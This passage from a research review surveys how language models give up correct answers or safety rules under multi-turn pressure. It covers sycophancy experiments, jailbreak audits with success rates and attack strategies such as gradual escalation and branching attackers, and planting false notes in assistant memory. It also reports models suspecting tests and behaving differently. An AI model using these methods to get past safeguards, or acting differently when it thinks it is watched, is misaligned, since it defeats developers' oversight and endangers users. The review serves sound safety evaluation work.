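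Whether the models changed their answers depended on what the assertion said and how it was labeled. Asserting an option that did not exist changed only 15.2% of answers. In another follow-up, labeling the assertion as an unrelated random string cut the rate from 97.0% to 52.0%. Hu and Qu see most of the effect as what social psychologists call informational influence (taking other people's views as evidence) rather than normative influence (going along with them to be accepted), since it remains when there is no group to please.

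A prompt never fully removes the speaker, though, because a model may treat an unattributed line as coming from the user or as something like an answer key. The models were also small (at most 9 billion parameters), and larger ones may be more sensitive to who is speaking. In the clinical study, a named wrong answer overturned 1.4% of GPT-4o's correct answers when it came from one physician and 22.0% when it came from three, but that test had no unattributed version for comparison.

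Even so, the clinical study supports the informational reading. When the message added that a clinical guideline supported GPT-4o's original answer, the rate fell from 22.0% to 0.7%, although the three physicians still disagreed with that answer. Weighing one source against another would explain that drop, but a need for the group's approval would not. "Peer pressure" is therefore a fair description of the test, but not an established explanation of why the model changes its answer.

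### Refusing valid corrections

A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score for resistance, but it also never corrects its mistakes. To measure this second problem, Tan and colleagues pressed models towards a wrong answer if their first answer was right, and towards the right answer if it was wrong. They used knowledge questions from many professional fields and safety questions with one safe answer. The user repeated the suggested answer over three turns, usually with an argument or appeal.

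| Model and type of question | Correct answers abandoned | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 51.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o, safety | 12.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 94.2% | 71.7% |

On knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B accepted nearly every correction and nearly every false claim. On safety questions, it was easier to mislead than to correct. GPT-4o kept most of its correct safety answers but rejected about three-quarters of the valid corrections. The gap between the two columns is more informative than either column alone because it shows how well a model distinguishes valid corrections from false claims. Training can shift both rates together, and a version of Llama trained only to resist accepted almost no valid corrections on safety questions.

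Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered just 27.32% of knowledge questions correctly after three misleading turns. But it had answered only 55.85% correctly before any pressure, so it kept about half of its correct answers. The result is also dated, because much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, which Tan and colleagues describe as state of the art.

A model that cannot check a claim may be unable to tell a valid correction from a false one if both come in the same form. In the clinical study, the quality of the explanation helped GPT-4o tell them apart to some extent. A valid explanation led it to correct 93.5% of its wrong answers, while a plausible but fabricated one overturned 31.2% of its correct answers. With no explanation for either answer, GPT-4o chose its own wrong answer over a physician's correct one about 70% of the time.

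### After a model has yielded

Some models take back a concession without any help. On deep puzzles, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the pushed answer at some point in 59.8% of conversations but ended with it in only 12.5%, so the rate at the last turn misses much of the wavering. Across all eight models, when a model took back a concession on a question with a known answer, it returned to the correct answer only 23% of the time. Otherwise, it gave some other answer or took no position.

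Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied whether models return to a correct answer after giving it up. They chose factual questions that a model had answered correctly when asked in two different wordings, then pushed a false answer for up to four turns. If the model adopted the false answer, they saved the conversation and asked the question again, either in the same conversation or in a new one.

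Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer in 300 conversations. It then answered correctly in 8.0% of continued conversations and 89.0% of fresh ones. The fact was therefore still available, but the model rarely stated it with the hostile conversation in its context. Other small models recovered within the same conversation. Qwen 3.5 4B was correct in 93.0% of continued conversations, and one DeepSeek model in all 62.

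The continued and fresh tests used different wording for the last question, so Dutta and colleagues repeated the comparison with identical wording on 46 of Llama's failures. The model answered 16 correctly with the full history, and 42 when they replaced the history with just the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. The full-history result varied between runs, as an earlier run had given 7 correct answers instead of 16.

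Taking back the false claim may not undo its effect on the model. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measured how much probability seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters assigned to a wrong answer before, during and after pressure. For the smallest model on one set of questions, the average was 17% before pressure, 90% under pressure, and still 67% after the user told the model to ignore the earlier claims.

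Shnaidman tested each model on two sets of questions, making 14 combinations. A retraction by the user fully restored the model's normal behavior in two of them, and asking the model to verify its answer did so in three. Deleting the hostile turns restored it in all 14. In five combinations with a large lasting bias, deleting only the strongest push left most of the bias in place. Neutral conversations of similar length had almost no effect, so length alone did not cause the bias. These results fit the idea that the model treats the conversation as evidence, so that text influences its answers for as long as the text stays in the context. The deleted turns also contained the model's own concessions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of those concessions from that of the user's claims.

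Deleting the history also removes anything useful in it. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule that automatically rechecked a changed answer in fresh conversations. In two small models, the rule cut persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But when the user had offered a genuine correction, correct final answers fell from 163 in 200 to none.

### What scripts leave out

How often a model gives up a correct answer in these experiments depends heavily on the script. Dutta and colleagues wrote twelve new versions of a one-message challenge and compared them with their original. On average, the yielding rate was 13 to 29 percentage points lower with the new versions, depending on the model. For one model, the rates for individual versions ranged from 22 points below the original to 8 points above it.

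Scripted messages also don't adapt to the model's replies. In Yang and colleagues' puzzles, models that held firm often quoted the clue that refuted the user's claim. An honest user might have accepted this and stopped, while a determined attacker might have invented a reason to disregard the clue. The script repeated the claim, so it may overstate the pressure from honest users and understate the pressure from attackers. The clinical study suggests that an invented reason can be more effective than repetition. A single fabricated explanation overturned about twice as many of GPT-4o's correct answers as ten rounds of repeating a wrong answer.

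Most of these scripts stop after three or four pushes, too early to show what happens in a long conversation. Over fifty pushes, the 1.3% rate of yielding on anchored facts would rise to about 20% if the chance of yielding at each push stayed constant, but it would stay close to 1.3% if nearly all the yielding came in response to the first push, as in the pooled results.

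## Audits with adaptive attackers: how often safety rules fail over many turns

Adaptive attackers test a model's safety rules harder than scripts do. Two audits, from December 2025 and May 2026, each ran one adaptive procedure against many models. No model in either audit resisted every attack. Attack success rates ranged from 8% to 100%, partly because the models differ greatly and partly because the two audits calculated them differently.

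### Fifteen closed models

The May 2026 audit, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), comes from Cisco, which sells security products. It covers 15 closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. Conley and Chang sent each model the same 2,006 single-turn prompts, or 30,090 in total, and ran 6,986 adaptive multi-turn attacks, about 466 per model.

The audits do not report how many turns each attack took, only that there were 1,456 conversations with an average of about 4.8 attacks each. Their failure rates therefore cannot be converted into a hazard per turn, and they do not show whether longer attacks worked more often.

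| Model | Single-turn attack success | Multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

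The other six models were four Claude models and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4. Their multi-turn rates were between 12.18% and 16.20%.

Attack success depended much more on the model than on the strategy. Averaged over all 15 models, success rates for the five main strategies ranged from 20.04% (gradual escalation) to 29.89% (role-play). Within each strategy, success rates against the most and least resistant models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

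Small differences between models mean little. With about 466 attacks per model, sampling error alone is roughly three percentage points either way for the more resistant models. Six of those models had rates between 11.16% and 13.53%, too close together to rank.

The overall rates also mix serious failures with minor ones. The single-turn prompts included requests for profanity and specialized advice, and the multi-turn attacks included attempts to extract a model's system prompt. Attack success rates by topic ranged from 3.70% of 54 attacks about bomb threats to 61.33% of 75 attacks about murder. Cisco's team chose difficult prompts for some sensitive topics, so these figures do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

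### What the reversed ordering means

Single-turn scores give some indication of a model's multi-turn resistance, but not enough to choose a model by. In single-turn tests, 18% of attacks succeed against Gemini 3 Pro and 34% against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. In multi-turn tests, Gemini fails 73% of the time and Nova 2 Lite 8%. Among the nine models in the table, the two tests rank 13 of the 36 possible pairs in opposite order. Two unrelated rankings would do so for about 18.

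The gap between a model's single-turn and multi-turn scores does not reliably measure the effect of adding turns. Conley and Chang describe GPT-5.4's change from 2.74% to 24.68% as a ninefold increase under multi-turn pressure, but they also call their design comparative rather than causal. Nova Lite's attack success rate fell from 63.61% in the single-turn test to 28.87% in the multi-turn test. If the multi-turn attacks had opened with the single-turn prompts, they would have succeeded at least as often, because extra turns cannot undo a success. The two tests must therefore have used different requests or different techniques, which may also explain some or all of GPT-5.4's rise.

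They recommend that developers publish both scores and people review any model whose scores differ by more than 15 points. That rule would flag Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate. It would miss Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate was more than four times as high in the multi-turn test but whose scores were within 15 points of each other. For anyone worried about persistent attackers, the multi-turn rate is a better guide than the gap between the scores.

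### How far to trust the Cisco rates

Cisco benefits if customers believe that models need outside protection, so the high overall rates deserve caution. This incentive gives less reason to doubt the differences between models, because Cisco has no obvious interest in making Nova 2 Lite look ten times as resistant as Grok.

The audit tested models without the system prompts, content filters and other safeguards that finished products usually add. The rates are therefore closer to what a developer would see with a bare model than what a consumer would see in an app.

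The accuracy of the judging is harder to assess because Conley and Chang took the success labels from existing records without rechecking them, and they give no error rate. If attacks ran to about ten turns, wrongly labeling 1% of replies as successful attacks could explain most of Claude Opus 4.5's 11.16% attack success rate, but not the 73% for Gemini 3 Pro or the 88% for Grok.

### Ten models and a branching attacker

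*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested ten models from eight developers. They included no models from Cisco's audit and no flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The paper's "1,000 harmful behaviors" are 100 forbidden behaviours, such as writing defamation or malware, each tried on all ten models.

TEMPEST is an attack program that runs several conversations with the same model in parallel. For each behaviour, Young allowed up to six branches of up to five turns each. The program abandons branches that seem unpromising and changes strategy in the others according to how the model resists. It stops when a judge model gives a reply the maximum harm score of 10.

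Six models failed on 96–100% of the behaviours and four on 42–78%. The last column of this table comes from the paper's query counts.

| Model | Behaviours on which the attack succeeded | Average messages sent to the model per behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 24 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 13 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 33 |
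| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 80 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 80 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 28 |

Mistral Large 3 failed at the first turn on all 100 behaviours, so a single-turn test with the same messages would have found every failure. For the more resistant models, Young reports averages of up to 22.7 turns. These averages must combine several branches, because no single conversation could go beyond five turns. The audit therefore measures how models respond to many short attempts by an attacker, and doesn't show how they behave late in a long conversation.

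The models did not all face the same amount of pressure. GPT-OSS 20B received nearly three times as many messages per behaviour as Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 that reasons before it replies. The program's habit of abandoning unpromising branches may explain the difference, since a model that refuses flatly gives the attacker little to build on. Kimi K2 Thinking might have failed more often if the program had kept going. (In both audits, the reasoning version of a model was more resistant than the version without reasoning.)

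Model size made no clear difference to attack success. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion, both failed on all 100 behaviours. The correlation between size and attack success was −0.12, although ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Attacks succeeded on at least eight of the ten models for 79 of the behaviours, and on at least one model for every behaviour.

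### One model as attacker, judge and target

DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and it was also one of the ten targets. The attack program received the judge's scores, so it could steer towards replies the judge would count as harmful, even if a person would not. In Owiredu-Ashley's *ADVERSA*, the attacker did not see the ratings.

To check the judge, DeepSeek, Young had a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, label a random sample of 500 conversations. The two agreed on 78.8%. Only DeepSeek flagged 74 of the conversations, and only Llama Guard flagged another 32. A judge that flags too much overstates the attacker's success, but Young calls DeepSeek's tendency to flag more a conservative bias that strengthens the findings.

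False alarms matter most for the models that received the most messages. If the judge wrongly gave the top score to 1% of harmless replies, a model that never failed would still appear to fail on about 55% of behaviours after 80 replies. The same error rate would add only a few percentage points after three replies. The near-total failure rates measured for Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 are therefore fairly reliable, but the 73% and 78% for the GPT-OSS models could be well above the true figures.

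Young's rates look much worse than most of Cisco's partly because Young counts successes per request, while Cisco counts them per attack. Cisco made about five attacks per model on most topics. If five independent attacks each had an 11.16% chance of success, Claude Opus 4.5's rate, at least one would succeed 45% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because real attacks aren't independent: some requests are much easier to refuse than others. The audits still don't give a good basis for estimating how much more resistant the closed models are.

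### Developers' own multi-turn tests

Both audits cover models that their developers have since replaced. Some multi-turn results for newer models appear in system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's abilities and risks. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

Anthropic's policy experts describe a synthetic user, including its goals and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes that user's messages. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Each topic has its own scoring rules, so the rates are not comparable across topics. In the tests on covert influence campaigns, for instance, even partial help towards a harmful goal counts as a failure. Those tests have 16 scenarios with ten conversations each.

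The table gives the share of conversations that passed, with Anthropic's margins of error. Claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer product, which adds a system prompt.

| Model | Child safety, no system prompt | Child safety, Claude.ai | Self-harm, no system prompt | Self-harm, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 84% (± 6) | 100% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
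| Sonnet 5 | 88% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 88% (± 5) | 98% (± 2) | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

In single-turn tests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.90% of harmful child-safety requests and 99.30% of risky self-harm requests. The multi-turn failure rates of 16% and 40% are far higher. They are not attack success rates, because a user in distress is not an adversary and the scoring rules assess whether the model handled a difficult conversation well, which is a higher standard than whether it gave harmful help. On self-harm, for example, reviewers criticised replies that acknowledged self-harm can bring relief, even though the same replies discouraged it and directed the user to human support.

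With the system prompt, Fable 5.1's pass rate rose from 60% to 94% on self-harm and from 84% to 100% on child safety. These gains support the view that Cisco's tests of bare models overstate how often finished products fail, at least for Claude. Developers who build on the bare model get this protection only if they add it themselves.

Anthropic's reviewers also reported that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. It was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to voice an extremist character when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. But it usually still withheld the most dangerous steps, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't show. In one influence-campaign test, it helped with the messaging but refused to supply the posting schedule and fake account histories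 that would have made the accounts look independent.

Anthropic built the models and designed the tests, and its choice of attacker may make the results look better than they should. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, is an older model with ordinary safety training and was not built for attack. Young cites work by Jiang and colleagues (2025) in which attacks succeeded more often when the attacking model was larger relative to its target. A stronger attacker might find failures that Opus 4.6 misses.

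### Changes from one release to the next

Newer models are not reliably more resistant. In Cisco's audit, multi-turn attacks succeeded more often against Claude Opus 4.6 (16.20%) than against Opus 4.5 (11.16%), and GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.2. But the success rate fell from 28.87% for Amazon's Nova Lite to 7.89% for Nova 2 Lite.

Anthropic's later system cards report similarly mixed results. According to Anthropic, Opus 5, released in July 2026, behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports better results than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons and worse results on surveillance and influence campaigns. Results on child safety and mental health were about the same. An overall average could hide these changes, which matter to a developer whose product deals with only one of the topics.

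Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted some decline in its safeguard scores. Mowshowitz was not worried, because most of the rates were still very high, and suspected that Fable 5.2 was often right where the scoring rules marked it wrong. This is a guess, but it is reasonable where the rules cover disputed matters of tone and advice.

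Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model refuses more firmly when it suspects a test, an audit will underestimate how often it fails with real users. This bias could also differ between models and distort their ranking.

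### Human attackers

Automated attacks are cheap. Young's audit cost about $2,400, or just under $3 per success. Skilled people may still find weaknesses that programs miss. Young cites Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), whose human attackers succeeded on more than 70% of requests over several turns, while automated single-turn attacks succeeded on less than 10%. The attacks differed in both the type of attacker and the number of turns, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from human skill.

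Public competitions can attract far more attackers than a laboratory can hire. Dziemian and colleagues' planted-text competition did, but it tested persistence across many chats rather than resistance within one conversation.

Developers also run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws in their models. Anthropic ran one before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests.

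This result is not directly comparable with the 11% and 88% success rates. The testers attacked a model protected by classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to another model, while Cisco attacked models without such protection. A universal jailbreak is also much harder to find than a single harmful reply, so the result does not rule out individual failures.

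Even for universal jailbreaks, 1,000 hours without a success does not rule out a small risk. If the chance of finding one were the same in every hour, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about one per 330 hours. At that rate, 1,000 equally skilled people who each spent an hour trying would find about three.

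## Does the conversation itself weaken a model, or only the number of attempts?

Controlled comparisons show that a model is more likely to comply if it appears to have complied earlier in the conversation, and less likely if it has refused. Much of the rise in failures over a long test also comes from the extra attempts. No experiment so far has separated the effect of earlier turns from that of repeated attempts in conversations dozens of turns long.

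### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) followed conversations for much longer than most researchers do. They tested the open models GPT-OSS 20B from OpenAI, Llama 3.2 3B from Meta and Gemma 4 26B from Google. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, for specialized medical advice or for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and Llama Guard 4 labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

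They number the messages in each conversation from zero, counting both the user's messages and the model's replies, so depth 1 is the model's first reply, depth 11 its sixth and depth 101 its 51st. For each model and request, they generated ten full trees of conversations up to depth 11, with each side writing two versions of every message. A full tree to depth 101 would be too large to generate, so they ran 2,500 single conversations to that depth.

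The last two columns of this table are calculated from their safe-response rates.

| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply | Hazard per reply, 2nd–6th | Hazard per reply, 7th–51st |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% | 12.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Llama, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% | 15.5% | 1.5% |
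| Llama, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% | 9.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemma, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Gemma, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% | 12.3% | 0.8% |

The calculation assumes that a model that fails once keeps failing, so the safe-response rate equals the share of conversations without a failure. For Llama and the medical request, that share fell from 100% to 43% over five further replies. If the hazard h was constant over those replies, then (1 − h)^5 = 0.43, and h is about 15%. The share then fell from 43% to 22% over 45 more replies, so (1 − h)^45 = 0.22/0.43, and h is about 1.5%.

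The share of conversations that were still safe kept falling, even as the chance that a safe conversation would fail at the next reply (the hazard) dropped to about a tenth of its early level. If the hazard had stayed at 15%, fewer than one conversation in 1,000 would still have been safe at the last reply.

The assumption may be wrong, because the conversations continued after an unsafe reply and the model could refuse again. A constant hazard of 18%, with 5% of failed conversations returning to safety at each reply, would also produce the 43% and the 22%. But the safe-response rate would then have almost levelled off by the 16th reply, whereas Salmani and Lewis describe a slow decline that continued much longer. The time of the first failure in each conversation would show whether the hazard was constant, and they recommend that future evaluations consider it.

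The hazard does seem to have risen after the first reply. In four of the six rows, every first reply was safe, but 9–15% of the intact conversations failed at each of the next five replies. Each first-reply rate in the short test comes from only 20 replies, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If the risk had been 9% from the start, all 80 first replies in those four rows would be safe only about once in 2,000 times.

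The follow-up messages were therefore more effective than the opening request. The accumulated conversation could explain this, but so could the wording, because the opening request was fixed while the simulated user was free to write the rest. In the other two rows, the model failed about as often at the first reply as at each of the next five.

### Milder messages and unsafe replies

Salmani and Lewis argue separately that the conversation history matters. Their judge also labeled the user's messages, which generally became safer as the conversations went on. After depth 30 to 40, about half or more were safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the model's replies continued to get worse. If only the latest message mattered, milder messages should have led to safer replies. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies remain in the context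 and make further compliance more likely.

They do not claim that this proves it, because a message can look harmless and still pursue a harmful goal. "Go on", for instance, is harmless by itself but asks for more harmful text when it follows an unsafe reply. They also warn that a hostile context may influence a judge that scores full conversations. They describe their result as a loss of safety under sustained persistence, not as an effect of length alone.

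The milder messages could also help explain why the hazard falls. A simulated user who eases off is less likely to break a model that is still refusing, and Owiredu-Ashley's attacker eased off in this way in its 30-turn trials. To test this, researchers would have to analyse the user's messages separately in conversations where the model had already failed and in those where it had not.

### Failures at the first attempt

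The completed *ADVERSA* test suggests that successful attacks tend to work early. Three of the four successful attacks worked on the first message. The fourth worked on the second, after GPT-5.2 had refused and the attacker had reframed the request. In the other 11 conversations, Owiredu-Ashley found that the replies varied at first and then settled into refusals by rounds 6 to 10.

The failure rate was 3 in 15 in the first round, 1 in 12 in the second, and zero over roughly 85 later attacks. If the risk had stayed at 20% per round, almost all of the remaining conversations would have failed. But with only five conversations per model, three pairings of model and goal that were easy to attack would be enough to produce the early cluster of failures. The attacker was trained on single messages, so it may also have been poor at following up after a refusal. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the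 models may have become firmer after recognising a persistent attack, but says the data cannot establish this.

The hazard can fall even without a conversation. *MultiBreak* includes results for scripted attacks run once, five times and ten times, starting afresh each time. Against a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with GPT-4o mini as judge, 26.6% of the scripts succeeded on the first run, 66.5% within five runs and 77.9% within ten. These figures imply a hazard of 27% on the first run, about 18% on each of the next four and about 8% on each of the last five. The model kept nothing from one run to the next, so it could not have become more resistant. The hazard fell because the scripts that worked easily succeeded early, leaving the harder ones for later runs.

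The same sorting may have contributed to the *ADVERSA* result and to the results of the scripted experiments in which, when models yielded, it was mostly at the first push. It explains the table above less well, because each row covers one model and one request, so the conversations in a row could differ only in how they happened to develop.

Extra tries can also make a multi-turn attack look stronger than it is. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time within five turns, compared with 35% in one, and attributes the gain to adaptation and the gradual weakening of the model's defences. Five independent tries, each with a 35% chance of success, would produce at least one success 88% of the time. The attacker may have adapted well, but these two rates are not evidence that it did.

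Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, found a similar problem when they compared five multi-turn attacks. When every attack had the same limits on turns, retries and restarts, the ranking changed substantially and some attacks lost much of their advantage.

### The same request in one message or several

Researchers can control for extra attempts by sending the same content either in one message or spread over several, and counting each version as one attempt. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) did this in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* with eight models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They labeled the results of 382 disguised harmful requests by hand. On average, the attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in one message and 24.1% of the time when spread over several.

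The average difference was small, but the differences for individual models were larger. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when spread over several messages and 8.3% worked only as a single message. For GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message and none worked only over several. Some of this is probably chance, since there were about 48 requests per model and a request with a moderate chance of success will often work on one try and fail on another. The models also had to decode the disguised requests, so the format may have affected their understanding as well as their willingness to comply. Among attacks that the model understood, the success rates were 28.7% and 36.1%.

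*MultiBreak* compares single messages with scripts of two to six turns and finds that longer scripts have a larger advantage. In the categories of harmful goals where single messages worked least often, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. *SafeMT* (2025), which tests models that process images as well as text, also finds more harmful replies in longer dialogues.

The *MultiBreak* comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of turns. The single messages and the scripts had the same goals, but different attack generators wrote them, and one generator may have been better. *MultiBreak* also selected scripts that had already worked on a set of test models. It highlighted the categories with the lowest single-message rates, so some of the increase in those categories could be regression to the mean. The growing gap shows that some long scripts are effective, but the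 length of the conversation may not be the reason.

### One attempt after different histories

The clearest evidence that conversation history matters comes from experiments that keep the last request fixed and allow only one try. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sent real cybersecurity questions from a public forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Before some of the requests, they inserted two invented replies in which the assistant had either refused or accepted an earlier copy of the same request. They used 50 questions that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, which gave 400 question-model pairs.

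| History before the request | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 75.3% |
| Two refusals | 57.8% |
| Two acceptances | 81.0% |

Refusals lowered compliance by 17.5 points and acceptances raised it by about 6. The number of tries was the same in every row, so it cannot explain the difference. In a smaller test with 20 questions, compliance was 42% after refusals, 68% after the assistant had accepted an unrelated task, and 77% after it had accepted the same task. Much of the difference therefore came from whether the assistant had been cooperative in general.

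These results fit the account in which a model treats the conversation as evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking. Full compliance with an ambiguous security question may be the right answer, so the results should not be read as failure rates. Refusals in the history had almost no effect on responses to clearly benign questions, and the models still complied in 397 of 400 cases.

When Yang, Hong and colleagues led up to a request through a fixed, step-by-step dialogue, overall compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, although it rose for two of the eight models. More than half of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. The dialogue may have made the requests easier to refuse by making their purpose clearer. The script was the same for every model and did not adapt, so a skilled attacker might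 have done better.

### Removing the history but keeping the attacker

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this directly in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. Their attack program wrote each message based on the model's earlier replies, for up to seven turns. Against Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 94.0% of the requests in a public benchmark. When they removed the history, so that the model received each message as if it were the first, the success rate fell by 25.5%, to roughly 70%.

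They conclude that these failures fundamentally rely on accumulated history. Removing that history reduced failures more than removing any other part of the attack, but 70% remained, so most of the failures needed only a well-chosen message, or several tries at one, rather than a shared conversation.

In the full attack, the program also replaced the model's refusals with neutral text before the model read the history again, which an ordinary user cannot do. The drop therefore measures how much a history with the refusals edited out helps an attacker, and an unedited one might help less. In a further test that kept the last request the same, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that inserting a refusal anywhere in the conversation or changing the order of the earlier turns reduced compliance.

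Repeating a request in an unedited conversation may gain an attacker little. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, compared three ways of making the same harmful requests: asking once, repeating the request with slight rewording after each refusal, and building up to it from harmless related topics.

| Model | Asked once | Repeated | Built up gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
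| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating requests raised the success rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points. For Llama 3, even two independent attempts, each with a 34% chance of success, would have given a 56% chance of at least one success. Earlier refusals may have made the model more likely to refuse again, or its answer to each request may have been nearly fixed, so asking again changed little. Repeating the requests in fresh conversations would distinguish these explanations.

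The gradual approach was far more effective than repetition in a conversation of similar length, so neither length nor the number of messages can explain its advantage. In a second experiment on seven older models, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues kept the number of turns constant and varied the order of the questions leading up to the final request. Against Llama 3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the questions became steadily more sensitive and 48% of the time when they came in random order. Against Mistral, it succeeded every time with either order.

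The small effect of repetition seems to conflict with Salmani and Lewis, who attribute the decline in their tests to users repeating the same harmful request. But their simulated user wrote its own follow-ups and could add context or change its approach, which is more than slight rewording. They also used only two requests, one of them for medical advice, where the line between a helpful and an unsafe reply is less clear than for most forbidden requests.

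Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) found in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* that, on average, about half of the user's messages from a successful attack were enough to reproduce it in a new conversation. The other messages may still have helped the attacker find an approach that worked.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would give an attacker the same number of tries with and without a shared history. It would also have to separate two kinds of memory, because a long conversation gives the attacker information as well as changing what the model reads. Three conditions would do this, with perhaps 50 tries in each:

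| Condition | What the attacker knows | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repetition | Nothing from earlier tries | Only the current message |
| Adaptive, fresh conversations | All earlier replies | Only the current message |
| Adaptive, shared conversation | All earlier replies | The whole conversation |

If the adaptive attacker does better than plain repetition when both use fresh conversations, the gain comes from learning what works. Any further gain in the shared conversation comes from the history's effect on the model, and a loss would mean the history had made the model more resistant. Li, Zhang and colleagues in effect compared adaptive attacks in fresh and shared conversations, but over at most seven turns, on an older model and with an edited history.

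Every message would have to make sense on its own. Otherwise a follow-up such as "go on" would fail in a fresh conversation only because the model had nothing to continue. The judge should see the original request and the latest reply but not the rest of the conversation, so that hostile context cannot affect its verdict.

The main result should be the hazard at each try, meaning the risk of a first failure among conversations that have not yet failed. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses this measure for correct answers. It keeps only conversations in which the first answer was right and estimates the risk of a first wrong answer at each of up to eight follow-ups. For safety rules, researchers would need to repeat each request many times and calculate its hazard separately, to avoid the sorting effect. The hazard calculated for Llama at late tries was 1.5%. At that rate, 1,000 conversations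 with no failure so far would produce about 140 failures over the next ten replies, enough to detect a doubling of the risk.

Two more versions of the shared conversation would help explain any difference. Deleting the model's refusals would test whether they act as evidence, and replacing the conversation with a harmless one of the same length would test whether length alone matters.

The answer would affect how developers protect their models. If a model weakens mostly because of the conversation history, limiting or restarting long conversations should help. But if fresh attempts work just as well, an attacker can open a new chat, and the developer would need to track repeated attempts across conversations.

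## Experiments with poisoned documents and stored memories

An assistant with a memory feature saves notes about the user and reads them in later conversations. Anyone who plants a false note can therefore influence the assistant even after the user starts a new chat, without taking part in that chat. Researchers have planted such notes in the memory of most of the recent models they tested, often with a single document, and the models frequently acted on them later.

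A manipulator can influence a model without talking to it if a user gives the model a document that contains the right sentence. Once that sentence is stored in memory, the memory system repeats it whenever it seems relevant, so the manipulator doesn't have to send fifty messages to keep up the pressure.

### One planted sentence

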